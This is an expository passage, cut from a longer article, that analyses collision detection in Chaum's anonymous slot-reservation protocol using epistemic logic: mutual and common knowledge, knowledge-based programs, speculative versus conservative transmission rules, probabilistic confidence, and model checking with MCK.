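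Suppose there are five participants. The first three request slot 2, the fourth requests slot 5, and the fifth makes no request. Slots 2 and 5 have result 1, so z is 3. After the reservation phase, nobody knows that any slot is free, because each of the four requesters has three participants unaccounted for and the fifth participant has two.

Suppose the first three participants have messages 1, 0 and 0. The transmission result of slot 2 is 1, so participants 2 and 3 discover that they have collided with at least two others. That leaves only one participant unaccounted for, so they know before slot 5 begins that it and the other remaining slots are free of collisions. Participant 1 sees its own message come back and learns nothing about collisions. Participant 4 will transmit successfully in slot 5 and never find out that it was alone there.

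### Four participants, two of whom know

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden illustrate the difference between participants with an example for n = 4. In the table, requests and messages are listed by participant, and results by slot:

| Run | Requests | Messages | Reservation results | Transmission results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 4, 3, 1, 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Alternative | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |

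In the actual run, participants 2 and 4 collide in slot 3 and hold back. Participant 1 transmits alone in slot 4, and participant 3 transmits alone in slot 1. Two reservation results are 0, so z = 2.

Participants 2 and 4 have each noticed the collision in slot 3. It involves two of the four participants, and the other two occupy slots 1 and 4. No other participant could cause a collision there, so participants 2 and 4 know that slots 1 and 4 are free of collisions, as is slot 2, which is empty.

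Participant 1 cannot tell the actual run from the alternative, because it has the same request, the same message and the same public record in both. In the alternative, the other three participants collide in slot 1, so participant 1 does not know that slot 1 is free of collisions. The paper's text places this collision in slot 4, but that must be a mistake, since only participant 1 requests slot 4 in the alternative.

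To show that participant 1 is also unsure about its own slot, we need a different alternative, and there is a simple one. Participants 2 and 4 happen to have the same message, so we can move them together without changing any messages:

| Where participants 2 and 4 are | Requests | Slot with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 3 (actual run) | 4, 3, 1, 3 | 3 |
| Slot 1 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 4, 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
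| Slot 4 | 4, 4, 1, 4 | 4 |
| No slot | 4, 0, 1, 0 | None |

All five runs have the same public record. Participant 1 also has the same requests and messages in all five, as does participant 3, so neither can tell which run is the actual one. Every slot has a collision in one of these runs, so neither participant knows that any particular slot is free.

Somebody therefore knows that slot 4 is free of collisions (S p holds), but not everybody does (E p does not hold). Only the two participants whose messages failed to get through know it, although participant 1, which has slot 4 to itself, would have the most use for the information.

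Participant 1 may still be fairly confident that it is alone in slot 4. Suppose that everyone chooses among the five options (no request or one of the four slots) with equal probability, and that each message is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other three participants then have 1,000 equally likely combinations of requests and messages. By Chaum's proof for a single round, the coins do not change these odds. Of the 1,000 combinations, 46 fit what participant 1 has seen, and in 40 of those none of the others chose slot 4. Participant 1 can therefore be about 87% sure that it is alone in its slot. It can be only 26% sure that there is no collision in any slot, which is true in 12 of the 46.

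### What the counting depends on

The same proof works with more or fewer slots than participants if we replace z by n minus the number of slots with result 1. In a large group like Herbivore's, if three out of 64 participants want to send, at most three slots have result 1, and at least 61 participants are unaccounted for. Private information can reduce that number by at most two, so nobody knows that any slot is free of collisions. The number could fall to one only if nearly all participants requested slots at the same time.

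Checksums would change the count slightly. If every packet carries one, everybody can detect a collision from the garbled packet, including participants that were not involved. Each slot where this happens contains at least three participants, so everyone can account for two more participants.

What a participant can tell about collisions also depends on what it may assume about the number of senders, as Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden point out. In a referendum where everyone has to vote, the number of participants without a request is 0, so the equation becomes z = 2 × (number of surplus pairs). Everyone can then work out the number of surplus pairs from the public record, but not where they are.

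The most important assumption is that nobody requests more than one slot. In Chaum's original sketch, a sender flips one randomly selected bit for each slot it wants to reserve, so it may request several. Two slots with result 1 might then belong to the same participant, so the results no longer account for any particular participant. If there are at least four participants and no limit on requests, nobody can ever know that a slot is free of collisions, even when all the reservation results are 1, because two or three of the others could have requested that slot whatever a participant has seen.

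## Why is collision freedom common knowledge in some runs and not in others?

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden remark that when z is 0 or 1, it is common knowledge that all slots are free, because the information is available to everyone. This is correct but needs an argument.

### The induction rule

The argument rests on a rule that turns one level of knowledge into all of them:

> If p implies E p in every situation, then p implies C p in every situation.

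To prove it, we show by induction on k that p implies E^k p in every situation. For k = 1 this is the assumption. Suppose it is true for some k, and take any situation where p is true. By the k = 1 case, everyone knows p, so p is true in every situation that any participant considers possible. Since p implies E^k p, E^k p is also true in all of those situations. So everyone knows E^k p, which is E^(k+1) p.

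In the diagram of dots and labelled lines, the assumption means that no line leads from a dot where p is true to one where p is false. A chain of lines that starts at a dot where p is true therefore never reaches one where p is false.

Halpern and Moses state a more general version, that if p always implies that everyone knows both p and q, then p always implies that q is common knowledge. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015) pairs this rule with the axiom that if p is common knowledge, then everyone knows p and knows that p is common knowledge. These two principles completely characterise common knowledge, even though its definition is infinitely long.

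The rule applies only if, in every situation without a collision, all participants know there is none. With two participants, a single slot and no shared results, both know there is no collision when neither requests the slot. But when only participant 1 requests it, participant 1 does not know that there is no collision. The rule therefore does not apply, even to the situation where both know.

### When at most one reservation result is 0

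For the two-phase protocol, let p be the statement "z is 0 or 1".

1. Every participant's local state includes all the reservation results. If z is 0 or 1, it has the same value in every situation that any participant considers possible, so p implies E p in every situation.
2. By the induction rule, p implies C p.
3. In every situation where z is 0 or 1, no slot has a collision, because at most one participant is left over once each slot with result 1 has taken one. Every chain from the actual situation ends in a situation of this kind, so it is common knowledge that all slots are free.

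The participants reach this state by the end of the reservation phase. If the first n − 1 results are all 1, they reach it one round earlier, since the last result cannot raise z above 1.

Such runs become rare as the group grows. Suppose each participant chooses among its n + 1 options (no request or one of the n slots) with equal probability. There are n! ways for everyone to pick a different slot, and n × n! ways for one participant to make no request while the others pick different slots. These add up to (n + 1)! of the (n + 1)^n possible combinations, or 37.5% for three participants, 19% for four and less than 1% for eight.

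The same proof would not work if "slot 1 is free" replaced "z is 0 or 1". Slot 1 can be free when z is 2, but then a participant needs private information to know it, such as the memory that it made no request.

### Everyone knows only when it is common knowledge

With three or more participants and one-bit messages, there is no run in which every participant knows from private information that a slot is free but they do not have common knowledge of it. If z is 2 or more, then for every slot at least one participant does not know that it is free.

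Suppose first that some slot has reservation result 1. An odd number of participants requested it, and they all transmitted. At least one of them got its own message back. Otherwise they would all have sent the opposite of the transmission result, which is impossible because the exclusive-or of an odd number of equal bits is that same bit. To the participant that got its message back, its request seems to have succeeded. It has z participants unaccounted for, where z is at least two, and these could have collided in any slot, so there is no slot that it knows to be free of collisions.

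If all the reservation results are 0, nobody's request seems to have succeeded, so this case needs a separate argument. Suppose first that some participant made no request. Since n ≥ 3, there are at least two others, who could have collided in any slot, so this participant doesn't know that any slot is free of collisions. If instead everyone made a request, the 0 results mean that each slot has an even number of requests, so everyone has collided with someone. It also follows that n is even and therefore at least 4. Each participant can account for itself and one other in its own slot, which leaves at least two who could have collided in any other slot.

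So mutual and common knowledge of collision freedom coincide. They do so because the senders least able to detect a collision are always present, and this depends on the messages being one bit long. Suppose three participants all request slot 2 and send two-bit messages, and that a sender always finishes a message it has started:

| Situation | Participant 1 sends | Participant 2 sends | Participant 3 sends | Result |
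|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 01 | 10 | 00 | 11 |
| Possible for participant 1 | 01 | 11 | 01 | 11 |

In the actual situation, no participant gets its own message back. All three discover the collision and conclude that slots 1 and 3 are free. But participant 1 can't rule out the second situation, where participant 2 gets its message back. Participant 2 would then consider it possible that it was alone in slot 2 and the other two had collided in slot 1. So everyone knows that slot 1 is free, but participant 1 does not know that participant 2 knows this.

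A checksum on every message would remove the difference in this example if the garbled message failed the check. Everyone would see the failure in the public record, so it would be common knowledge that all three were in slot 2.

### What an outsider could work out

More generally, with three or more participants and one-bit messages, a fact about the requests and messages is common knowledge at the end of the protocol exactly when an outsider who knows the protocol's rules could infer it from the public record. This is why common knowledge is so limited here.

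One direction follows from the induction rule, because everyone can see the whole record. To prove the other direction, we need to show that a chain connects any two situations with the same public record. We call a situation *plain* if each slot with result 1 has exactly one requester and nobody else has made a request.

First, a chain leads from every situation to a plain one:

- If some slot has result 1, choose a requester that got its own message back. Leave it as it is and rearrange the others to make the situation plain, with messages that match the transmission results. The chosen participant cannot tell the difference.
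- If all results are 0 and someone made no request, leave that participant as it is and withdraw all requests. Again it cannot tell the difference.
- If all results are 0 and everyone made a request, first withdraw all requests except those of two participants in the same slot. Neither of these two can tell. Then withdraw their requests too, which the others cannot tell.

Second, two steps connect any two plain situations with the same record. They go through a third plain situation, in which some participant i is as in the first and another participant j is as in the second. These two requirements could clash, for instance if i and j would be in the same slot. But there are at least two candidates for j and at most one of them clashes with i, so we can choose one that does not. Then i cannot distinguish the first situation from the third, and j cannot distinguish the third from the second.

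Participants' private memories may therefore add to what individuals know, but they add nothing to what is common knowledge. If participants are free to make no request, it is never common knowledge that a collision exists, because every public record also fits a plain situation, which has no collisions.

The chains in this proof need at most six steps, so E^6 p implies C p for any such fact, no matter how many participants there are. In the muddy children puzzle, by contrast, the level of knowledge the children need grows with the number of muddy foreheads.

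The case with only two participants is an exception. Each can remove its own contribution from every reservation result to see what the other requested, so all requests are common knowledge between them. If neither requests a slot, z is 2, and they have common knowledge that both slots are free. The outsider would see two zeros and couldn't tell whether the participants had been silent or had collided. With a third participant, this method no longer shows for certain who made the remaining contributions.

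### A collision that everyone knows about

Participants can have mutual knowledge that *some* slot has a collision without having common knowledge of it. Suppose four participants make the requests 1, 1, 2, 2. All reservation results are 0, and nobody transmits. Each participant knows that its own slot has a collision, so everyone knows that some slot has one.

The following three situations have the same public record:

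| Requests | Who knows that some slot has a collision |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | Everyone |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | Participants 1 and 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Nobody, since there is none |

Participant 1 cannot distinguish the first situation from the second because in both it requested slot 1 and saw a 0, and it cannot find out whether participants 3 and 4 collided elsewhere or stayed silent. Participant 3 made no request in the second situation, so it cannot distinguish the second situation from the third. The chain ends in a situation without a collision.

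So in the actual run, E p is true and E² p is false. Participant 1 knows that someone else has noticed a collision, since another participant must share its slot, but it doesn't know that everyone has.

More collisions would not help. If six participants request slots 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, participant 1 must still consider it possible that all but one of the others were silent.

### Common knowledge among whoever requested the slot

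The four participants do not have common knowledge of a collision, but the two in slot 1 seem to have more than individual knowledge of it. Each knows that the slot has a collision, that whoever else is in it knows this too, and so on. But neither knows who the other is, so this is not common knowledge between participants 1 and 2.

Groups like this are familiar outside computing. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (2023) gives the example of firefighters who start clearing a burning building together before anyone knows which of their colleagues will turn up. To describe them, one needs an *indexical* group, a function S that assigns a set of members to each situation. Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, defines knowledge for such a group as follows:

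- **E_S p:** everyone who belongs to S in the current situation knows p.
- **C_S p:** E_S p is true, E_S E_S p is true, and so on without end.

In the diagram, a step from one situation to another now counts only if some participant who belongs to S in the first situation cannot tell the two apart. Membership in S can change after every step, so the participants to consider for the next step can change too.

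Let S be "whoever requested slot 1", and let p be "slot 1 has reservation result 0 and at least one participant requested it". Whenever p is true, every member of S knows it, because each remembers its own request and sees the 0. *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names* (Bílková, Christoff and Roy, 2021) shows that the induction rule also works for groups whose membership varies, so p implies C_S p. A result of 0 means that the number of requests is even, and since p rules out zero, there must be at least two. So whenever p is true, it is common knowledge among the members of S that slot 1 has a collision.

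The collision is common knowledge among the requesters as an indexical group, meaning whoever has made a request, but not among the same people listed by name. Suppose the requests are 1, 1, 0, 0. Participant 1 cannot exclude 1, 0, 1, 0, where participant 3 is the other requester. Participant 2 has made no request in that case, so it cannot exclude that nobody has. This prevents common knowledge in the fixed group of participants 1 and 2. The members of the indexical group in that case are participants 1 and 3, who both know about the collision, so participant 2's uncertainty does not matter.

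Bílková and colleagues also construct a small model in which a named group consists of exactly two people. A fact is common knowledge in the named group, but not between those two people as listed individuals. They show that the reverse can also happen.

The clause "at least one participant requested it" is necessary. If nobody requested it, the group is empty, and "everyone in the group knows" is true of any statement, including false ones. Van der Meyden therefore assumes that a group always has a member when deriving that whatever the group knows is true.

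Participants in an anonymous protocol are uncertain about who belongs to the group, so some logics for groups defined by a property are unsuitable here. Humml and Schröder (2022), in *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups*, develop a logic for statements such as "it is common knowledge among doctors that smoking is unhealthy", but they assume that there is no uncertainty about membership. Bílková and Sedlár (2023), in *Epistemic Logics of Structured Intensional Groups*, give a general framework for logics that drop this assumption.

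### Members who do not know that they belong

A participant always knows whether it requested slot 1, but it may not know whether it belongs to the group "whoever is in a collision". If three participants collide and all send a 1, none of them knows that it belongs to this group. The group then has no common knowledge of the collision, since no member knows about it.

Van der Meyden defines a weaker notion of belief for cases where members of a group S may be unsure that they belong to it. Participant i believes p relative to S if i knows that *if* it belongs to S, then p is true. This is useful for faulty machines, which may not know that they are faulty, but it would be misleading here. Every participant knows that if it is in a collision, there is a collision, so the three senders have "common belief" in a collision even though they have detected nothing.

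We can instead choose a group whose members know they belong to it, such as "whoever requested slot 2 and got back the wrong message". The induction rule applies to this group as it did to the requesters of a slot with result 0, so its members have common knowledge of the collision. With one-bit messages, the number of members is always even. If the transmission result is 1, an odd number of senders sent a 1, which leaves an even number that sent a 0 and got back the wrong message. If the result is 0, the members are the senders that sent a 1, and their number is even. A participant that notices a collision in the transmission phase therefore knows that at least one other has noticed it too.

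*Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (Alpturer, Ruj and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definitions to machines that can crash. The group is "whoever has not crashed so far", whose members must all decide on a value in the same round.

### The protocol itself has to be common knowledge

All these conclusions depend on the set of runs, which contains only runs where everyone follows the protocol. The analysis therefore assumes it is common knowledge what the protocol is and that everyone follows it.

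The participants' knowledge depends heavily on the assumption that everyone obeys the rules. Suppose three participants request slots 1, 2 and 3, so all reservation results are 1 and z is 0. If we also allow runs in which participant 2 breaks the rules by requesting several slots, participant 1 can no longer exclude that participant 2 requested all three slots and participant 3 requested slot 1. Slot 1 would then have three requests and the others one each, so all the results would still be 1. Participant 1 therefore no longer knows that its slot is free of collisions, even though everyone obeyed the rules.

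Even if everyone knows that everyone obeys, z = 0 may not produce common knowledge. Suppose participant 1 considers it possible that participant 3 suspects participant 2 of requesting several slots. All three still know that the slots are free, but participant 1 does not know that participant 3 knows this. Common knowledge would also fail, one level higher, if a participant only considered it possible that another had a doubt like participant 1's.

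Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*. Their model can specify separately whether participant b knows participant a's strategy (the rule that determines what a does after each possible history), whether a knows that b knows it, and so on. They apply it to two participants who have to agree on one of their two input values, where one has a 0 and the other a 1. The two have exchanged these values reliably, so the inputs are common knowledge. Participant a then chooses the output by taking either the smaller or the larger value, and does not announce which. It takes the smaller one, so the output is 0.

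The output is common knowledge exactly when a's strategy is. If b does not know the strategy, b does not know the output. If b knows the strategy but a does not know that b does, then a does not know that b knows the output. The proof continues in the same way at every higher level.

Sierra Miranda and Studer say this shows that consensus requires common knowledge of strategies. But their theorems cover only this one example, and the result depends on a's silence. If a announced the output, b would not need to know how a had chosen it. Chaum's protocol resembles the silent case, because participants cannot announce which slots they requested without giving up their anonymity. They have to interpret the public record using the rules they expect each other to follow.

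Participants in this model may not know each other's strategies, but Sierra Miranda and Studer note that the model still assumes common knowledge of the game's structure, including which actions are possible and where they lead.

### When everyone has to make a request

Changing the rules changes what is common knowledge, even in runs where the participants do and see the same things. For example, the protocol might be used for a referendum in which it is common knowledge that everyone has to vote and therefore has to request a slot.

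Since z is then twice the number of surplus pairs, the participants have common knowledge of that number, and therefore of whether there is a collision. Without compulsory voting, they could never have common knowledge that there is a collision.

In the run with requests 1, 1, 2, 2, everyone makes a request even when requests are optional. Making requests compulsory does not change this run, but it removes 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 0 from the set of runs, so the chain that led to a situation without a collision no longer exists.

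With three or more participants, however, z must be 0 for everyone to know that a particular slot is free of collisions. If z is larger, at least one participant has two or more others unaccounted for, who could be together in any slot.

If it were instead common knowledge that at most two participants ever want to send, no slot could have three requests. Every slot with result 1 would then have exactly one request, and this would be common knowledge whatever the results in the other slots were.

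How the participants learn of such a rule also matters. Suppose an organiser tells each of the four participants privately that everyone is going to vote, and none of them knows that the others have been told. After the requests 1, 1, 2, 2, participant 1 can infer that everybody has made a request and has therefore noticed a collision. The others can infer the same, so E² p is now true, where p is the proposition that some slot has a collision. But as far as participant 1 knows, participant 2 was not told and still considers 1, 1, 0, 0 possible, so E³ p is false. The private messages add only one level of knowledge, while a public rule would make p common knowledge.

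## Should a sender transmit when it cannot rule out a collision?

In all the runs so far, a participant transmitted in the slot it had requested unless it knew of a collision there. It could instead transmit only if it knows there is *no* collision. The choice matters because participants often know neither. In the four-party run with requests 4, 3, 1, 3, for example, participant 1 is alone in slot 4 but cannot tell whether two others are there too, so it would transmit under the first rule but not under the second.

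### Programs that test for knowledge

Both rules are *knowledge-based programs*, meaning protocol descriptions whose tests refer to what a participant knows. For example, the knowledge-based version of the ordinary instruction "if x = 0, add 1 to y" is "if you know that x = 0, add 1 to y". Halpern uses the knowledge-based version in *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* to show how much a program's behavior depends on its surroundings. If the participant can see x, the instruction works like the ordinary one. If the participant cannot see x and x could be any number, it never adds anything. If it cannot see x but x is 0 in every run, it knows that x = 0 and adds 1 to y at every step.

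A knowledge-based program specifies what a participant needs to know but not how the participant finds it out, which can save messages. *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) describes a sender that repeats a bit every round until the receiver acknowledges it. If every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive, the sender transmits ten times. A sender that repeats the bit only until it knows that the receiver has it would transmit five times, because after five rounds it knows that the first copy has arrived.

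No computer can run a knowledge-based program directly. What participants know depends on the set of runs, the runs depend on what the participants do, and what they do depends on what they know. *Synthesis from Knowledge-Based Specifications* (2013) remarks that this "appears circular, but it is not viciously so". The solution is to treat the program as a specification and look for an ordinary program that meets it:

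1. Replace each knowledge test with an ordinary test of the participant's local state.
2. Work out all the runs of the resulting program.
3. Check whether, in those runs, each ordinary test is true exactly when the knowledge test it replaced is true.

If the check succeeds, the ordinary program *implements* the knowledge-based one. A knowledge-based program may have no implementation, one, or many (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and colleagues, *Knowledge-based programs*, 1997).

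Halpern and Moses give an example of a program that no protocol can implement. Since messages on their five-round line always arrive, sending the bit once should be enough, so they try the rule "send unless you know that the receiver will eventually get the bit". Under this rule, if the sender sends, it knows that the bit will arrive, so it should not have sent. If it never sends, the bit will never arrive, so it should send. The program was in a draft of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues for several months before anyone noticed the problem.

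The two rules for Chaum's protocol avoid this problem because they depend only on what a participant knows at the moment, not on what will happen later, and because participants forget nothing. Nobody tests for knowledge in the reservation phase, so the requests alone determine what each participant knows when slot 1 begins. That knowledge determines who transmits in slot 1, which determines what everyone knows when slot 2 begins, and so on. Each rule therefore leads to exactly one way of behaving.

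### What the two rules amount to

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden call the rules *speculative* (transmit unless you know that your slot has a collision) and *conservative* (transmit only if you know that it has none).

The speculative rule comes down to the simple test from the counting proof: back off if your reservation result is 0, and otherwise transmit.

For a participant's own slot, the conservative rule reduces to one condition, z ≤ 1. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden had expected the rule to need a much more complicated implementation, because a participant can know in many ways that a slot is free. Most of these ways, however, concern slots that the participant did not request.

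The conservative rule produces different runs, so participants might know different things under it. But the two rules make no difference until the reservation phase ends. At that point, a participant whose reservation result is 1 has z others unaccounted for, so it knows that its slot is free of collisions exactly when z ≤ 1. If z is 2 or more, nobody transmits in slot 1 under the conservative rule. Everyone could have predicted this silence from the public record, so nobody learns anything from it, and the participants are in the same position for slot 2 and every later slot.

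Under the conservative rule, therefore, either everyone who made a request transmits or nobody does. The rule requires only individual knowledge, but whenever it allows anyone to send, the participants have common knowledge that all slots are free.

This caution greatly reduces the number of messages that get through. Suppose all n participants want to send, none knows that the others do, and each picks one of n slots at random. The conservative rule lets them send only if they all pick different slots, which has probability n!/n^n. Under the speculative rule, a participant's message gets through if nobody else picked the same slot, which has probability ((n − 1)/n)^(n−1).

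| Participants | Probability that the conservative rule lets anyone send | Average number of messages that get through, conservative | Average number of messages that get through, speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 9.4% | 0.38 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.19 | 2.05 |

The conservative rule performs worst when only one participant wants to send. In a group of three, a lone request leaves two reservation results at 0, so the sender can never transmit. The other two could help by making dummy requests. If each does so independently at random, the best probability is 60%, which lets the sender transmit in 40% of runs.

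### When a collision must never happen

For some shared resources, a collision is worse than a long wait. For example, two computers that write to the same file at once may destroy it. In *Symbolic Synthesis for Epistemic Specifications with Observational Semantics*, Huang and van der Meyden describe a conservative test for access to such a resource, in which a participant may start using it only if it knows that nobody else will be using it after the next step.

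An absolute guarantee requires a test like this. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) proves the Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, which says that if a fact p must be true whenever a participant performs an action, the participant must *know* p when it acts. If it acted without knowing p, there would be some situation in which it had the same local state but p was false. Since its choice depends only on its local state, it would act in that situation too, violating the requirement that p be true.

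Suppose a rule must ensure that nobody transmits in a slot that someone else has also requested. By the principle, every sender must then know that its slot is free. If z is 2 or more, nobody can know this when slot 1 comes up, so nobody transmits there, and the same argument as before covers the later slots. The conservative rule lets participants send in all the remaining cases, so no rule that meets the requirement lets them send more often.

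To get more messages through without risking collisions, the designer would have to change what participants can observe. For example, if each reservation result showed the number of requests, and not just whether that number was odd or even, everyone could see which slots were free.

### Knowledge and high probability

Most channels can tolerate an occasional collision, so a sender may only need to be fairly sure that its slot is free. Take the four-party example again, with all five options (no request or one of the four slots) equally likely as before. Participant 1 has requested slot 4 and sees the reservation results 1, 0, 0, 1. The requests of the other three could then be any of 13 equally likely combinations:

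| What the other three did | Combinations | Is slot 4 free? |
|---|---|---|
| One requested slot 1, two made no request | 3 | Yes |
| One requested slot 1, two requested slot 2 | 3 | Yes |
| One requested slot 1, two requested slot 3 | 3 | Yes |
| All three requested slot 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One requested slot 1, two requested slot 4 | 3 | No |

Slot 4 is therefore free with probability 10/13, or about 77%. The speculative rule lets participant 1 transmit at this level of confidence.

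Now suppose that every message consists of L random bits and that participant 1's message comes back intact. If two others were in slot 4, their messages must have been identical and cancelled out, which happens with probability 2^−L. The probability that the slot was free rises to

> 10 / (10 + 3 · 2^−L).

For a one-bit message this gives the 87% from before, and for eight bits 99.9%. With 100 bits, the remaining doubt is about 2 in 10^31. But the probability never reaches 1, so participant 1 never *knows* that it was alone. Longer messages also don't help it decide whether to transmit, since it gains this confidence only afterwards.

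The probability that a slot is free depends on how busy the channel is, but whether a participant knows that it is free does not. Suppose one of the four participants sees a 1 for its own slot and a 0 for every other slot. Its slot is free with probability 77% if each of the others makes a request 80% of the time, as in the example, and with probability 99.8% if each does so only 10% of the time. The participant does not know that its slot is free in either case, so the conservative rule forbids it to send. On a quiet channel, the rule therefore blocks messages that would almost certainly have got through.

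Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, investigate what a participant must believe when it acts under a condition that only needs to hold with high probability. They find that the participant may sometimes act even when it is certain that the condition does not hold. In their example, Alice and Bob want to fire together, and when Alice fires, Bob should fire too with probability at least 95%. Alice sends Bob two messages, each with a 10% chance of being lost. Bob fires if he receives at least one, and replies to tell her whether he will fire. Alice fires regardless of his reply. Since Bob receives at least one message 99% of the time, the protocol meets the requirement. But in 0.9% of cases, Bob receives neither message and his "no" reaches Alice, so she fires knowing that he won't.

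The requirement does constrain the participant's average degree of belief. Zamir and Moses prove that a participant's average degree of belief in a condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition is true when it acts. The theorem assumes that, given the participant's local state, whether it acts is independent of whether the condition is true. Both rules here satisfy this assumption because the local state determines whether the participant transmits.

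We can check the theorem for the speculative rule with four participants and the same odds as before. For a participant that has requested a slot, there are 125 equally likely combinations of the others' requests, and 76 of them give it a reservation result of 1, so that it transmits. In 24 of these z is 0 or 1, so it is certain that its slot is free. In the other 52 it is 10/13 sure. Its average confidence is

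> (24 × 1 + 52 × 10/13) / 76 = 64/76 ≈ 84%,

and its slot is in fact free in 64 of the 76 cases. A designer who wanted at least 80% of transmissions to avoid a collision could therefore use the speculative rule, even though the sender is less than 80% sure in more than two thirds of the cases where it transmits.

If the designer required a sender to be at least 80% sure *every time* it transmits, the sender could transmit only when z ≤ 1, which is the conservative rule. With these odds, any threshold up to 10/13 gives the speculative rule, and any higher one gives the conservative rule.

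The higher the required average success rate, the less often a sender can transmit when in doubt. Zamir and Moses show that if a condition holds with probability 1 − ε² when a participant acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε the participant is at least 1 − ε sure of the condition when it acts. For example, a sender that needs a 99% success rate must be at least 90% sure of success at least 90% of the times it transmits.

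### Knowing that a message has arrived

After transmitting, a sender has to decide whether to try again in the next run of the protocol. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden express this decision in terms of nested knowledge. The sender can stop when it knows that all the others know its message. In Halpern and Moses, the sender can similarly stop once it knows that the receiver knows the bit, which it would learn from an acknowledgment. In Chaum's protocol nobody sends acknowledgments, so a sender has to work out from the public record what the others have learned.

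Suppose a slot has reservation result 1 and transmission result x. A participant that did not request the slot knows that someone in it sent x, even if there was a collision, because an odd number of bits whose exclusive-or is x must include at least one x. A participant that did request the slot may learn nothing, since it may have been the only sender. But if its own message comes back reversed, it learns that the other senders include one that sent a 0 and one that sent a 1. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden had missed this case until the model checker produced it.

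Their 2010 paper defines delivery separately for each slot. The sender must know that every other participant knows that somebody else sent this bit in this slot. With three participants, the sender knows this only when z ≤ 1. The speculative rule therefore gets more messages through than the conservative one, but a sender can be certain that its message got through only in runs where the conservative rule would also have let it transmit.

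The follow-up paper no longer requires the others to know which slot the bit came from. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden distinguish two versions of delivery, and found an exact test for each with three, four and five participants:

| Version | What the sender must know about each other participant j | When a sender with message x knows this |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | j knows that someone other than j is sending x | z ≤ 1, or at least two slots with reservation result 1 have transmission result x |
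| Weak | j knows that someone, possibly j itself, is sending x | At least one slot with reservation result 1 has transmission result x |

Two slots are enough for strong delivery because nobody requests more than one. Every participant is therefore outside at least one of the two slots and can be sure that somebody in that slot sent x. All of this follows from the public record, so it is common knowledge.

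In the four-party example, participants 1 and 3 both have message 1, and slots 4 and 1 both have transmission result 1. Both senders know that they have achieved strong delivery, although neither knows that its slot is free. If participant 3's message had been 0, only slot 4 would have carried a 1. Participant 1 could not then have ruled out that participants 2 and 4 had also sent a 1 in slot 4. In that case, participant 2 would have seen its own bit come back and could have thought it was the only one sending a 1.

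Strong delivery can hold even when the sender's own message did not get through. Suppose all four participants have message 1, participants 1 and 2 collide in slot 3, and the other two transmit in slots 1 and 2. Participants 1 and 2 hold back, but the test for strong delivery is still true for them because two slots carry a 1. That would be fine for a fire alarm, where it matters only that everyone hears about the fire. In a referendum, two votes would be missing, and voters who followed the test would not try again. Voting therefore needs the slot-by-slot definition.

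But that definition has a drawback similar to the conservative rule's. If one of three participants sends alone, the other two know its bit immediately, since neither of them requested the slot. The sender does not know that they know, because all three might have sent the same bit in that slot. If it must be certain before it stops, it will repeat its message forever. Strong delivery has the same problem, while weak delivery lets the sender stop after the first run. With longer messages, a sender could also stop once it was sure enough that it had sent alone.

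### Finding the tests by guessing and repairing

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden found these tests with MCK, a model checker that can handle knowledge with perfect recall. The user guesses an ordinary test that might be equivalent to the knowledge test. MCK checks whether the two agree in all runs. If they don't, MCK prints a run where they differ, and the user works out what they overlooked and corrects the guess.

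With three participants, they used this method to find out when participant i knows that somebody is using slot s and that there is no collision in it. They already knew that a single 1 among the reservation results might hide a three-way collision, so their first guess required a second 1:

| Guess: slot s has reservation result 1, and… | Run in which the guess is wrong |
|---|---|
| another slot also has result 1 | Participants 1 and 3 request slot 3, and participant 2 requests slot 1. Participants 1 and 3 know that slot 1 is free. |
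| the same, *or* i requested a different slot and saw a 0 there | Only participant 3 makes a request. Participants 1 and 2 know that its slot is free. |
| the same, *or* i did not request s | None |

The counting rule explains both counterexamples, since the participants that know the slot is free have at most one other participant unaccounted for. The last repair also covers the case that the previous repair added, so the final test is simply whether another slot has result 1 or i did not request s.

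Each of these guesses was correct but left out some cases, so every repair only had to add a missing case. When repairs go in one direction like this, the method is certain to finish, because the user can always add a complete description of the run that MCK printed, and the number of runs is finite. Recognizing the general pattern behind a run takes human insight. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden leave open the question of which programs always need repairs in only one direction.

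The user has to wait for the model checker after every guess, so speed matters. The follow-up paper compares the original protocol with the version in which a trusted party replaces the coins. These are the times in seconds for checking the final tests:

| What MCK checked | 3 participants, with coins | 3 participants, no coins | 4 participants, no coins | 5 participants, no coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
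| When a participant knows of a collision before transmitting | 50 | 16 | 167 | 1,096 |
| Which bits a participant has received | 7,200 | 127 | 378 | 1,957 |
| When a sender knows of delivery | 7,350 | 34 | 251 | 1,979 |

With the coins, MCK ran out of memory on all of these checks for four and five participants.

Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden report that checks take longer as the guesses improve, because the program becomes more complex. In their measurements without coins, this holds for three and four participants but not for five. With five participants, the same three checks took between 4,800 and 5,500 seconds for the crudest first guess, that every knowledge test is false, and less than 2,000 seconds for the final program.

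### What the tools do now

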